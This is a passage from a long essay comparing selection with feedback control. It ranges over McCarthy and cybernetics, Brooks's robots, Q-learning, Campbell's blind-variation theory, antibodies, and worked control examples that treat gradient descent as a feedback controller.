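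In 2007 McCarthy gave a more prosaic explanation, saying that he had to call the workshop something. He and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had been collecting papers for a cautiously titled volume, *Automata Studies*, and McCarthy was disappointed that so few of them dealt with artificial intelligence. The volume did include Ashby's paper on the intelligence amplifier, so work from both traditions still appeared in the same book in 1956.

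McCarthy also had a technical objection. As a graduate student he had considered representing a brain and its environment as finite automata, machines that move among a fixed number of states. The mathematician John von Neumann encouraged him to write up the idea, but McCarthy decided against it because he couldn't see how the structure of such a machine could represent knowledge.

McCarthy also saw a difference in method. He said that Wiener, McCulloch and Ashby thought about building machines, while the people at Dartmouth thought about writing programs. He was partisan, but his account largely fits the machines and programs of the period.

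### Brooks's robots without plans

In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, challenged the search tradition from within artificial intelligence. The standard design for mobile robots dated back to Shakey, built by the Stanford Research Institute in the late 1960s. Shakey turned camera images into a model of its surroundings, searched the model for a plan, and carried out the plan. Brooks objected that such models took a long time to build and went out of date as soon as something moved. He thought a robot should instead look at its surroundings again whenever it needed information, using the world as its own model.

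His robots consisted of layers of small finite-state machines that connected sensors to motors. In one robot, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it toward distant places. Higher layers could override lower ones, and the lower ones kept working if a higher one failed. No layer compared plans. Another robot, Herbert, wandered around the laboratory's offices collecting empty soda cans.

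Brooks defended his approach by arguing that evolution took far longer to produce animals that perceive and move well than to get from there to human reasoning. He inferred that perception and movement are the hard part. But the time evolution took is a poor guide to what engineers will find difficult, because evolution doesn't design things deliberately, as engineers do.

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied in 1991 that reacting to what is in view isn't enough for activities that depend on absent things, such as anticipating what another person will do. Alonso Vera and Simon argued in 1993 that Brooks's robots did process symbols, because their internal signals stood for things in the world. Their argument defended the symbolic account of intelligence by broadening it, and conceded that some symbol systems don't plan. When Nils Nilsson, who had worked on Shakey, told McCarthy in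 the 2007 interview that Brooks's machines resembled the automata McCarthy had rejected, McCarthy answered, "I don't know about that."

Kirsh's objection is a better argument for stored knowledge than for search. A robot that remembers where the kitchen is can head there by a fixed rule without comparing routes. Brooks had shown that a robot can move competently without selection, but only on tasks where its sensors supplied most of the information it needed.

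### Reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learner tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy to get more reward in the long run. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who founded the modern field, trace it to two main lines of work. One is the study of trial and error in animals. Edward Thorndike proposed in 1911 that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response if satisfaction follows it. The other is optimal control, for which Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming in the 1950s. Dynamic programming calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it.

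*Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* (Sutton, Barto and Williams, 1991) separates two kinds of control problem. In tracking, the engineer supplies a path or level for the system to follow, as with a thermostat. In optimal control, the engineer supplies only a measure of success. Nobody can write down in advance how every limb of a walking robot should move, but it is easy to define success as moving forward without falling over. The robot must find a good trajectory as well as follow it.

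Their main example is Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989. The learner keeps an estimate $Q(x,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $x$ and acting optimally afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. After each action it observes the reward $r$ and the next state $x'$, and updates the estimate:

$$Q(x,a)\leftarrow Q(x,a)+\beta\left[r+\gamma\max_b Q(x',b)-Q(x,a)\right]$$

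Here $\beta$ is the step size and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose the estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The reward plus the discounted future value is $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 5 to 10, which gives 5.5. Watkins proved that the estimates converge to the true values if there are finitely many states and actions, the step sizes shrink suitably, and the learner keeps trying every action in every state.

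The formula takes a maximum over several actions, which is selection. The learner also steers one course of events, because each of its actions determines what it faces next. Sutton's Dyna system added planning by applying the same update to both real experience and experience simulated by a learned model.

In *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Barto told Communications of the ACM that "Trial and error is search." Harry Klopf's ideas had started their research, and Barto recalled that Klopf rejected homeostasis, or keeping a steady state, as a model of intelligence because he thought intelligence was about maximizing. The founders of reinforcement learning thus kept the homeostat's trial and error but gave up its goal of a steady state.

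### Ideas, mathematics, money and people

The two traditions did disagree about ideas. McCarthy thought intelligence required represented knowledge, and he saw no place for such knowledge in feedback circuits. But people in each tradition used ideas from the other. Simon applied the theory of feedback mechanisms to factory production in a 1952 paper, four years before the Logic Theorist. Marvin Minsky, another founder of artificial intelligence, told McCarthy that McCulloch had influenced him but Wiener hadn't.

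Differences in mathematics probably did more to keep the traditions apart. Feedback engineers described continuous quantities with differential equations and asked whether a system was stable. Search researchers needed to handle expressions of any length, and McCarthy invented the programming language Lisp for this purpose. He had written his doctoral thesis on differential equations and knew them well, but they didn't suit his problem. Control engineers paid less attention to optimal control, the part of their field closest to search, than to tracking because, as Sutton and colleagues note, tracking was easier to analyse and compute.

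Artificial intelligence grew so quickly because of its funding. When McCarthy and Minsky asked for a room, a secretary, two programmers and a keypunch at MIT, the head of their laboratory offered them six graduate students as well. Larger sums came from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, after the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider persuaded officials to pay for basic research relevant to military command systems. McCarthy believed that progress would have been much slower if the field had needed the approval of established scientists. But this was new money, so the field's growth doesn't show that it took funds from cybernetics.

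Personal contact also mattered, both when McCarthy avoided Wiener and when the fields later reunited. Watkins already saw reinforcement learning as step-by-step dynamic programming when Barto spent a sabbatical at Watkins's Cambridge college in the spring of 1989. In Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025*, Watkins said this happened "by sheer good luck". He took Barto an early draft, and they passed another to Sutton.

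## Whether all adaptation comes from blind variation and selective retention

Ashby's homeostat recovered from bad wiring by trying new settings at random until one worked. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that every gain in fit comes about in roughly this way. Fit here means a match between a system and its world, such as between a polar bear's fur and the Arctic, or a street map and the streets. Campbell called the process blind variation and selective retention. Something produces variants without foreknowledge of which will succeed, and the successful ones last. He made the claim in a 1960 paper on creative thought and developed it in a 1974 essay, "Evolutionary Epistemology".

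If Campbell was right, control depends on selection to reach a goal. A thermostat keeps a room warm without comparing candidates, so its success would have to come from selection within its workings or from selection that happened before it was switched on.

### What "blind" means

Lamas and Dressino (2000), in *La epistemología evolutiva en la obra de Donald T. Campbell*, quote three conditions that Campbell set for blindness. The variants must not depend on the circumstances in which they appear. A correct trial must be no more likely at one point in the series than at another, and no more likely than any particular incorrect trial. A trial must not correct the previous trial or use the direction of that trial's error.

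So a search can be blind without being random. Someone who has lost a ring in a field can walk up and down it in strips. The route is regular, but it is blind because it doesn't depend on where the ring is. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, the theory's most prolific defender, lists scans and grids among the ways of producing blind variants (Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*). The variants needn't be equally probable either. Some stretches of DNA mutate much more often than others, but the mutations are still blind as long as useful ones don't become more frequent when the organism needs them. The search for the ring stops being blind if the searcher carries a metal detector and turns toward the louder tone, because each turn then uses the direction of the error.

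### The argument

Gary Cziko, who defended Campbell's theory in his book *Without Miracles*, quotes its four basic statements in the chapter *The Development and Functioning of Thought* (Cziko, 1995). Campbell held that blind variation and selective retention is fundamental to every genuine increase in knowledge or fit. The process needs a source of variation, a consistent way of selecting, and a way of preserving what works. He also held that any process that shortcuts it contains knowledge that earlier blind variation and selection produced, and that the shortcut itself operates partly by blind variation and selection.

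Campbell added that variation and preservation work against each other. An organism that copied its genes perfectly would never produce anything new, while one that copied them very badly would lose whatever already worked.

Campbell's last argument for the theory proceeds by elimination. It appears in Bickhard and Campbell (2003), *Variations in Variation and Selection*, which the philosopher Mark Bickhard completed after Campbell's death. In outline:

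1. Some process could have gone many ways, but it regularly meets a certain standard.
2. It does so by luck, because of earlier guidance toward the standard, or because the standard selects among its results.
3. Luck doesn't explain regular success.
4. Earlier guidance is itself a kind of fit, so it too came from luck or selection.
5. Regular success therefore always traces back to selection.

The conclusion supports Campbell's claim about where shortcuts come from, which I will call the origin claim. It doesn't support his further claim that every shortcut still works by blind variation, which I will call the operation claim, because a process that came entirely from selection could now work without it.

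The list of options also omits guidance that arrives during the process. A heat-seeking missile's designers guided it in advance by building in a steering rule, but they didn't know where the aircraft would be, so the missile measures that in flight.

### Substitute selectors

Campbell relied on shortcuts to explain why people and animals rarely seem to act blindly. A blind man who wants to leave an unfamiliar house can feel his way along the walls until he finds the door, but he may fall down the stairs first. With a cane he still explores blindly, but his cane hits the furniture before his shins do. A device that measured distances with infrared light and turned them into tones would let him explore the room without moving. Campbell thought vision works like this device, as a substitute for moving around.

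A vicarious selector, in Campbell's term, tests variants in place of a slower or more dangerous test. For example, a taste for sweetness lets an animal choose nourishing food without waiting to see which diet starves it. The taste can be wrong, since saccharin is sweet but has no food value. Principia Cybernetica Web explains that a retained selector can itself undergo variation and selection, which produces a nested hierarchy.

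Campbell distinguished eleven levels, from genetic adaptation and simple trial and error, through sense organs, habit, instinct, thought, imitation and language, to cultural accumulation and science. The bacterium *E. coli* is an example of trial and error without memory. It swims in a fairly straight line while conditions improve, and otherwise tumbles and sets off in a random direction. A person arranging furniture is at a much higher level. To make room for a piano, you can imagine the sofa under the window, notice that the piano would then block the bookcase, and try another arrangement in your head. You then have to move the actual furniture only into the arrangement you select.

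The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a similar picture in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He called a mechanism that speeds up selection a "crane" if ordinary selection could have built it, and a "skyhook" if it would have needed a miracle. He thought nature contains many cranes and no skyhooks.

The hierarchy makes the origin claim plausible for brains and sense organs. The operation claim is harder to accept, even for vision. People may look in several wrong places before they find the door, but once their eyes point toward it, light from the door forms an image on the retina. The eye doesn't produce a range of images and keep the one that matches.

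### Testing the claims on a thermostat

Suppose an open window cools a room to 18 degrees, and the thermostat turns on the heater until the room returns to 20. The origin claim can account for the thermostat, because engineers developed thermostats by trying designs and discarding bad ones. But the thermostat's correction depends on the direction of the error, and Campbell's definition of blind variation excludes corrections of that kind. The thermostat also tries no alternatives, so it has none to discard. In the homeostat, the random switching satisfies his definition, but the feedback between the magnets doesn't.

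Campbell could answer that the thermostat only applies an old rule, so no genuine increase in knowledge takes place. This answer works less well for a cruise control that keeps opening the throttle while the car is too slow and keeps closing it while the car is too fast. On a hill, the throttle settles at whatever opening holds 100 km/h. The new setting fits a hill that the designers never saw, and the cruise control reaches it by adding up errors over time, without trying several openings and keeping the best.

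Simonton concedes the equivalent point about calculation. To approximate the square root of 2, we can start with a guess $x$ and repeatedly replace it with the average of $x$ and $2/x$. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. Simonton says the steps of such algorithms can't count as independent blind variations, because each reduces the error of the one before.

*The Organization of Knowledge* argues that Campbell's theory can't explain how substitute selectors regulate behaviour, because it leaves out the way a system is organised. For example, selection explains why shops sell thermostats that work, but to explain why a room returned to 20 degrees, we have to describe how the sensor, the rule and the heater are connected.

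### How antibodies come to fit

Immunology provides the best case for Campbell. An antigen is a substance, such as part of a virus, that provokes an immune response, and an antibody is a protein that binds to it. In the early twentieth century Karl Landsteiner found that animals can make antibodies against synthetic chemicals that don't exist in nature. Animals seemed unlikely to keep a stock of antibodies for chemicals nobody had yet invented. In 1940 the chemist Linus Pauling proposed that the antigen acts as a mould, and that the antibody folds against it and keeps that shape. This is an instruction theory, in which the environment directly shapes whatever comes to fit it.

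The immunologist Niels Jerne proposed the opposite in 1955, that the body makes a great variety of antibodies in advance and the antigen only selects those that happen to bind to it. Frank Macfarlane Burnet improved the theory two years later with clonal selection, in which each immune cell makes one kind of antibody and multiplies when that antibody binds an antigen.

Gustav Nossal and Joshua Lederberg tested this in 1958 by immunising rats against two kinds of bacteria and examining single cells. Each active cell made antibodies against only one of the two kinds. In the 1960s, researchers unfolded antibody fragments and let them refold with no antigen present. The fragments regained their ability to bind, so the antigen can't have served as a mould.

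We now know that immune cells produce the variety of antibodies by cutting and joining gene segments in different combinations. In humans this gives around two million possible antibodies, and random changes at the joins give many more. During an infection, the cells that bind the antigen also mutate their antibody genes at roughly a million times the normal rate. These mutations are more common at certain positions in the genes, but they are blind in the sense that a mutation is no more likely to occur because it would improve binding. Cells with better antibodies then multiply more.

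In a passage that opens Cziko's chapter *From Providence Through Instruction to Selection*, Jerne observed that biologists had repeatedly used instruction to explain things that resemble learning, then replaced that explanation with selection. One of his examples was bacterial resistance. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew many separate cultures of bacteria and exposed them all to a virus. If the virus had caused the resistance, the cultures should have had similar numbers of survivors. Most had few or none, but some had very many, because a resistant mutant had arisen early and multiplied before the virus arrived. Jerne went on to ask whether learning in the brain might also turn out to be selection.

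Some learning does look like blind variation and selective retention. When a father tells his child that something is a butterfly and not a bird, the child still has to guess which features matter, and may guess wrong several times. But people who throw balls while wearing goggles that shift their view to one side soon use the direction of their misses to correct their aim. Immunity also has an exception to Jerne's pattern. In a defence known as CRISPR, many bacteria copy a fragment of an invading virus's DNA into their own genome, where it later guides an enzyme to matching DNA. The fragment fits the virus because it was copied from it. The biologists Eugene Koonin and Yuri Wolf therefore argued in 2009 that CRISPR inheritance is Lamarckian, meaning that the environment causes the change the organism needs.

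### One-step and cumulative selection

Blind variation would be extremely slow if each variant had to be a complete solution. The biologist Richard Dawkins demonstrated this in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a program whose target was a line from *Hamlet*, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". The line has 28 characters, each a letter or a space, so there are $27^{28}$ possible strings, or about $1.2\times10^{40}$. One-step selection generates a new string at random every time. At a million strings a second, it would take about $4\times10^{26}$ years on average to produce the line.

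Dawkins's program used cumulative selection. It started with a random string, copied it many times with occasional random errors, kept the copy closest to the target, and repeated the process with that copy. It reached the target after 43 generations on its first run, and after 64 and 41 on the next two. Dawkins didn't say how many copies each generation contained. If there were 100, the first run required only 4,300 strings.

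The errors are as blind in this program as in one-step selection. The program needs far fewer tries because it keeps partial successes, which it can do only because it counts how many letters are correct. *Universal Selection Theory* (Cziko, 1995) gives the example of a thief with a stolen bank card, who has no such count. There are 10,000 four-digit codes, and a wrong one gives no clue about the right one, so the thief can only keep trying. If the cash machine showed which digits were correct, ten tries would always be enough.

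Dawkins acknowledged that the program is misleading in one way, because natural selection has no distant target to compare organisms with. An intermediate form has to be useful when it appears. The program shows how powerful cumulative selection is if useful intermediates exist, but doesn't show that they exist for any particular organ.

The conditions that favour cumulative selection can also make blind variation unnecessary. Cziko describes a farmer looking for the best amount of fertiliser, knowing that too little or too much reduces the crop. The farmer can add more each year until the yield drops. Cziko admits that this involves little blind variation beyond the first guess. When results improve steadily toward a single peak, they also show which direction to try next. Backpropagation, the method for calculating each weight's effect on a neural network's error, also uses this kind of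 information, and Cziko counts it as instruction. But a process that only climbs can get stuck on a low peak, as in the delivery-route problem, and Cziko thinks it needs a blind jump to escape.

### Guided guesses

Most of Campbell's critics have written about creative thought. The philosopher Paul Thagard objected in 1980 and again in 1988 that scientists don't produce hypotheses blindly. They have a problem in mind and use analogies and existing theories to find ideas that might solve it. Similarly, a mechanic doesn't begin by examining the muffler when a car won't start.

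Campbell agreed that most hypotheses are sensible, but in a reply that Cziko quotes, he insisted that "wise or stupid, restraints on the search space do not explain novel solutions." He thought that earlier trials had supplied the wisdom, and that finding anything new still required blind trials among the remaining possibilities. Stein and Lipton (1989) defended him by comparing a scientist's heuristics to an organism's existing structures, which also limit what evolution can produce next.

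This reply is right about the last step but incomplete about the earlier ones. Suppose that 100 different faults could stop the car, all equally likely, and that the mechanic's experience narrows them to four. Ashby measured selection in bits. By that measure, experience supplies about 4.6 of the 6.6 bits needed to identify the fault, and testing supplies the other 2. An explanation of how the mechanic found the fault so quickly has to include both.

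Campbell's supporters disagree about how much of a heuristic search is blind. *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020) responds to Bruce Neilson, who holds that Campbell would call even a deterministic program blind if its heuristics might be wrong. The disputed example is the Logic Theorist, a program that kept transformations that made a formula more similar to its goal. The paper argues that these heuristics are not blind and narrow the search, leaving only the search among the remaining options blind. Campbell's text favours this reading, because he contrasts applying what is already known with generating alternatives blindly. Neilson's reading would also make the theory nearly impossible to refute, because even a thermostat's corrections would count as blind, given that its sensor could be faulty.

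Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suggested that the dispute had lasted for half a century because neither side had defined creativity or blindness. He describes an idea by three numbers between 0 and 1. One is $p$, the initial probability that the person produces it. Another is $u$, how useful it turns out to be. The third, $v$, measures how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand. In his 2022 version, blindness is $1-v$, and the creativity of an idea is

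$$c=(1-p)\,u\,(1-v)$$

An idea with $p=0.1$, $u=0.9$ and $v=0.5$ has a creativity of about 0.41. Simonton's example of partial blindness is James Watson, who used models to work out how the four bases of DNA pair. Watson knew that one of four arrangements had to work, so $v$ was about 0.25 for each.

This measure allows an idea to be partly guided and partly blind. That is Simonton's answer to the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner, who argued in 2010 that hypothesis formation is guided rather than blind. She thought that every attempt to reconcile guidance with the theory failed, some by making the theory trivial, and that the two sides disagreed less about facts than about how to interpret them. Her charge of triviality has some force against Simonton's formula, because $1-v$ is a factor in creativity and so a creative idea has to be partly blind by definition. Simonton replies that someone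 who already knew an idea would work would have tried it immediately, so it wouldn't have been original.

He also makes testable predictions. People who don't know which ideas will work should produce many useless ones, their ideas shouldn't improve steadily, and they should sometimes return to one they had set aside. He finds many discarded variants and some returns to earlier ideas in Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*. He acknowledges that single cases can't confirm the theory, and he recommends compiling a large, representative sample of well-documented creative work. If highly creative people usually got their best ideas on the first try, he would accept that the theory fails for exceptional creativity. He dismisses a 2022 experiment in which exposing people to randomness didn't make them more creative. He is right that it doesn't test the theory, since blind variants needn't be random.

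The psychologist Liane Gabora objects to comparing creative thought with evolution. Natural selection works on a population of distinct organisms, but a person usually has one half-formed idea and keeps changing it in response to circumstances. Simonton answers that variants can come one after another, and Bickhard and Campbell say that a poor analogy with biology doesn't matter, because variation and selection is a general form of explanation. These answers address the lack of a population, but not the possibility that each version of an idea corrects the last, which would make the process more like steering than selecting.

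### Whether the thesis can fail

Evidence from biology could have refuted the thesis but didn't. John Cairns and two colleagues reported in 1988 that *E. coli* bacteria short of their usual sugar seemed to produce the mutation they needed to digest another sugar more often than other mutations. If so, the mutations weren't blind. According to Cziko, Donald MacPhee and his colleagues later found evidence that stress interferes with DNA repair and so raises the rate of all mutations, useful or not, which is consistent with blind variation.

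Campbell's last paper, published posthumously in *Evolution and Cognition* (1997), still attributed all improvements in fit to selection. Cziko is more cautious. He points out that a locksmith can press a blank key into a lock and file it where the lock leaves marks, so that the lock shapes the key. He concludes that Campbell "does go too far" if he means that every mechanism producing fit works by selection. The operation claim is therefore testable, and locksmiths, thermostats and cruise controls show it is false.

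Cziko keeps the origin claim, arguing that any mechanism able to generate new fit by instruction must itself have come from selection. He would have said the same about Cairns's bacteria if they had turned out to direct their mutations. *The Principle of Blind Variation* goes further and postulates that earlier blind processes can explain every non-blind one. A critic would need the complete history of a mechanism to refute this. The postulate is still a reasonable assumption about eyes, brains and thermostats, because nobody has another good explanation of how such complicated things arose.

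The origin claim has more trouble with simple cases. A new car engine runs more smoothly once its parts have worn against each other, although nobody had to select metal for its ability to wear down. Bickhard and Campbell could call the wear selection, since they describe gravel on a road that way. Passing cars knock the stones in all directions, and those that reach the edge stay there. In the engine, the high spots wear away and the rest of the metal remains. But if this is selection, so is almost any process in which some arrangements last longer than others. Calling a system a product of selection would then no longer tell us whether anything in it compared candidates.

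## Whether feedback control is hidden search, or search a form of control

Engineers may have developed the thermostat by trying designs and discarding bad ones, but whether a finished thermostat also searches is a separate question. Roger Moore, a speech researcher at the University of Sheffield, argues that negative feedback is itself an iterative search. Conversely, some control engineers treat well-known optimization algorithms as feedback controllers. If either reduction held completely, selection and control would be the same process.

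### Feedback as a search over actions

Moore (2016), in *PCT and Beyond*, builds on William Powers's perceptual control theory. Powers held that living things act to keep their perceptions at certain reference values. For example, a driver who wants to arrive by six has to see a certain speed on the dial, and to see that speed, has to feel a certain pressure under the foot. Each feedback loop's output sets the reference value for the loop below it. Powers arranged these loops in nine levels, from the intensity of a sensation up to what he called system concepts. If errors persist in the system as a whole, a process he named reorganisation changes the loops themselves, much as the switches did in Ashby's homeostat.

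Moore begins with an agent that acts without measuring. It needs an exact model of how the world responds, and any error in the model or unexpected disturbance spoils the intended result. With feedback, the agent only has to keep reducing the difference between what it intends and what it perceives. It still needs to know which way to act, since a thermostat wired backwards heats a hot room. It also usually can't find the right action in one step. A thermostat measures degrees, but the heater's setting is an amount of power, and no formula known in advance converts one into the other, so the loop adjusts the power repeatedly until the temperature is right.

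Moore then imagines someone who wants to light one part of a large room and faces a panel of unmarked switches. The person can only try switches at random until the right lamp comes on. Moore considers this the same kind of process as the thermostat's, and concludes that negative feedback is a search over possible actions for those whose perceived results best match the intention.

He uses the word "search" broadly, equating it in a footnote with what engineers call optimization, including smooth adjustment toward a minimum. In that sense, his conclusion is nearly true by definition. If search means generating options and comparing them, only one of his two examples qualifies. The person at the switches tries several candidates and keeps the one that works. A simple thermostat turns the heater on at 18 degrees whether the room was at 17 or 19 a minute earlier, so it can't be comparing the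 results of two settings.

Moore's argument is better for harder cases. If an agent can't see the results of its actions in time, or if small adjustments would leave it stuck at a mediocre result, it has to predict what several possible actions would do and choose among them. Moore identifies this with planning, and with an "imagination mode" in Powers's theory in which remembered perceptions replace new ones. This is search, but the agent does it because simple feedback isn't enough, which suggests that simple feedback is not itself search.

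### A hot tub and a formula

The commenter who thought Demski had search and control backwards gave the example of a hot tub that is at 60°F and should be at 102°F. We could try many sequences of turning the heater on and off, but we already know that none will do better than leaving it on while the water is too cold. A cook, though, may have to finish a dish to discover that it had too much salt from the start. The commenter thought search is for problems like the cook's, where we don't yet know how our actions affect the result.

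A small calculation supports this for the tub. Suppose the tub loses no heat by itself. Let $x$ be its temperature minus the target, and let $u$ be the change that the heater or a cold tap makes over the next ten minutes, so that the next state is $x+u$. We want to bring $x$ to zero without using too much energy, so we look for the actions that minimise

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\left(x_t^2+r\,u_t^2\right)$$

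where $r$ sets how heavily effort counts against discomfort. Even if we allow only whole-degree changes between −10 and 10, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose the first ten actions. If $u$ can be any number, there are infinitely many.

We don't have to examine any of them. Doubling the starting error and every action multiplies the total cost by four, so the lowest total cost from state $x$ has the form $Kx^2$ for some number $K$. That cost is made up of the cost of the next step and the lowest cost from wherever that step leads:

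$$Kx^2=\min_u\left[x^2+r\,u^2+K(x+u)^2\right]$$

The expression in brackets is lowest where its slope in $u$ is zero, which gives $ru+K(x+u)=0$. The best rule is therefore

$$u=-kx,\qquad k=\frac{K}{r+K}$$

Putting this rule back into the equation gives $K^2=K+r$. With $r=1$, $K$ is about 1.618 and $k$ about 0.618. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) gives the same derivation for any system whose next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the action.

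If the tub is 10 degrees too cold, the rule adds 6.2 degrees, then 2.4, then 0.9, for a total cost of about 162. Removing the whole error at once would cost 200, and removing half of what is left each time would cost 167. The controller finds the best action with one multiplication. The designer didn't have to compare candidates either, because the rule comes from solving for the point where the cost's slope is zero, which isn't selection. The commenter pointed out that noisy sensors don't necessarily change this. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a system's state, combines noisy readings by formula, so the controller still doesn't have to try out candidates.

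Demski agreed with most of this but thought the commenter was wrong to link search with ignorance. He argued that search works best when we have a good model. Chess programs search even though the rules are perfectly known and nothing is random or hidden. Chess is as fully understood as the tub, but it has no short formula for the best action. Search can also become necessary without any loss of knowledge. Bertsekas notes that if the controls can take only certain values, such as a heater's fixed settings, finding the best sequence may require time-consuming computation. The commenter's claim needs a small correction. People search when they have no good rule for the best action, which may be because they don't understand the system or because they understand it and no simple rule exists.

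### Working backward from a rule to a cost

The tub's rule minimises a cost. If every good controller did the same, Moore's conclusion might survive, because each would behave as if it had searched for the lowest-cost actions, and so would arguably search implicitly. The engineer Rudolf Kalman considered a precise version of this condition in 1964 and found that it does not hold. According to *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (Karafyllis, Vokos and Krstic, 2024), he asked whether every feedback rule that stabilises a linear system is optimal for some meaningful cost, which for linear systems is one positive quadratic term for the state plus another for the action.

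In the tub, the rule $u=-kx$ multiplies the error by $1-k$ at each step, so the error dies away for any $k$ between 0 and 2. At $k=1.5$, a tub that is 10 degrees too cold becomes 5 degrees too warm, then 2.5 too cold, then 1.25 too warm. This works in the end, but it isn't optimal for any $r$ of zero or more, because $k=1$ would make the first action smaller and every later error and action zero. The same comparison shows that no $k$ above 1 is optimal.

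For the remaining values we can solve for the cost that makes the rule optimal:

$$r=\frac{1-k}{k^2}$$

So $k=0.5$ is optimal when $r=2$, and $k=1$ is optimal when effort carries no penalty. Being optimal for a cost of this form is a real property of a controller, since it guarantees that the tub's temperature never overshoots and would stay stable even if someone installed a heater with almost twice the expected effect.

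We can make $k=1.5$ optimal if we allow a wider range of costs. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) proves that every stabilising linear rule is optimal for some positive quadratic cost, if the cost may include a term that multiplies the state by the action. For the tub, the paper's method gives, for example, $9x^2+8xu+2u^2$. This is positive unless $x$ and $u$ are both zero, and the rule $u=-1.5x$ minimises its total over time. But for a given error, the cost of a single step is lowest at $u=-2x$. The cost favours overcorrection because we derived it from a controller that overcorrects.

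With no restriction on the cost, the exercise is trivial. The cost $(u+kx)^2$ is zero whenever the controller follows its own rule, whatever $k$ is. Suppose an electrician wires the tub backwards, so that $k=-0.5$ and the heater adds 5 degrees to water already 10 degrees too hot. The error grows by half at every step, but the total cost stays at zero. Zanon and Bemporad rule out such cases by also requiring the state to settle at zero, and the calculation then returns a different rule that stabilises the system.

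The claim that every controller implicitly searches for the lowest-cost actions is therefore false for ordinary costs of error and effort, and trivial if any cost is allowed. Even where it holds, it concerns only which actions the controller takes. The tub with $k=0.618$, for example, takes the lowest-cost actions but finds them by multiplying, without searching.

A controller's behaviour also doesn't determine a unique cost function. Zanon and Bemporad proved that in general infinitely many quadratic cost functions lead to the same stabilising rule. This is a mathematical version of Demski's remark that a controller's objective is "very subjective". *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) describes inverse optimal control as a way to "reverse engineer" a cost function from observed behaviour, but the method assumes that the behaviour was optimal for some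 cost function of a chosen form. The method can estimate the weights in that function, but the estimates aren't evidence that the system had a cost function, let alone that it searched for the minimum.

Sometimes the cost function is chosen after the controller is designed. Karafyllis and his co-authors designed feedback rules that stabilise a moving tank of liquid, then constructed a cost function and proved that the rules minimise it. They explain that finding the best rule for a cost function chosen in advance is essentially impossible for nonlinear systems with more than a few states. In such cases engineers can have a working controller even though no person or program has found the actions that minimise a cost function they cared about beforehand.

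### Gradient descent as a controller

The reduction in the other direction starts from an exact match. Consider again the model with one parameter $w$ and an error of $(w-3)^2$. The slope of the error is $2(w-3)$, so if $x=w-3$ is the distance from the best value, a gradient descent step of size $\alpha$ gives

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-2\alpha x_t=(1-2\alpha)\,x_t$$

This is the tub's equation with $k=2\alpha$. A proportional controller's action is a fixed multiple of the error, so gradient descent is a proportional controller on this problem. With a step size of 0.1, $k$ is 0.2 and the distance to the minimum shrinks by a fifth at each step. With a step size of 0.5, $w$ reaches the minimum in one step. The stability limit is also the same. At a step size of 1, $k$ is 2, and $w$ jumps from 0 to 6 and back forever. At 1.1, it jumps from 0 to 6.6, then to −1.3, moving farther from the minimum each time.

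Unlike the tub's controller, which stores its target temperature, gradient descent has no record that the best value is 3. It measures the slope, which is zero there. In *Control Interpretations for First-Order Optimization Methods*, Hu and Lessard (2017) therefore treat the slope as the reading to drive to zero, and the algorithm as an integral controller, which adds up its readings over time as a cruise control does. The sum stops changing only when the slope is zero. *Tannenbaum's gain-margin optimization meets Polyak's heavy-ball algorithm* (2024) divides the system into controller and controlled system differently but reaches the same result, that the algorithm finds the minimum exactly when the feedback loop is stable.

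The match is useful because it explains how faster algorithms work. If a model's error curves 100 times more steeply along one of its two parameters than along the other, the steep direction limits the step size. With the standard step size, the distance along the shallow direction shrinks by only 1% per step. The heavy-ball method adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous movement to each step. Hu and Lessard show that this is a lag compensator, a standard control component that strengthens slow, steady signals and weakens rapid ones. With $\beta=0.9$, it multiplies slow signals by about 10 and roughly halves fast ones. A lag compensator can make a loop fragile, and the heavy-ball method does fail to converge on some functions that plain gradient descent handles. Nesterov's method, also popular, adds a response to changes in the slope, which makes the loop less fragile. *A Passivity-Based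 Analysis of First-Order Momentum-Based Methods* (2026) describes both methods, and several others, as a single controller with different settings.

*Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues, 2021) reviews work that connects optimization algorithms to physical systems in a feedback loop. The usual way to run a power grid cheaply is to predict demand, solve for the cheapest mix of generators in a model, and apply the answer. If clouds cover the solar farms, the answer is out of date. With feedback, a controller measures the grid, takes a small gradient step in the generators' settings, and measures again. It needs to know how the measurements respond to small changes in the settings, but it doesn't need the whole model, and it compensates for a constant disturbance without measuring it directly. The computer doesn't have to solve the equations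 that determine how power flows, because the grid itself satisfies them.

However, a grid, unlike a computer's memory, takes time to respond. Hauswirth and colleagues give an example with two equally good settings, at 1 and −1. On its own, the algorithm moves from its starting point to 1. When it is connected to a simulated system that responds slowly and oscillates slightly, it can end up at 1, end up at −1, or become unstable, depending on the size of its corrections. The designer has to make the corrections small enough for the equipment to keep up.

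If control means correcting one course of events, these results show that gradient descent is control, at least on simple functions. They don't show that selection is control, because gradient descent on such a function never compares two candidates. Best-of-n does compare candidates, and no similar equation describes it, because the first reply, however bad, has no effect on the second.

### Steering the next trial

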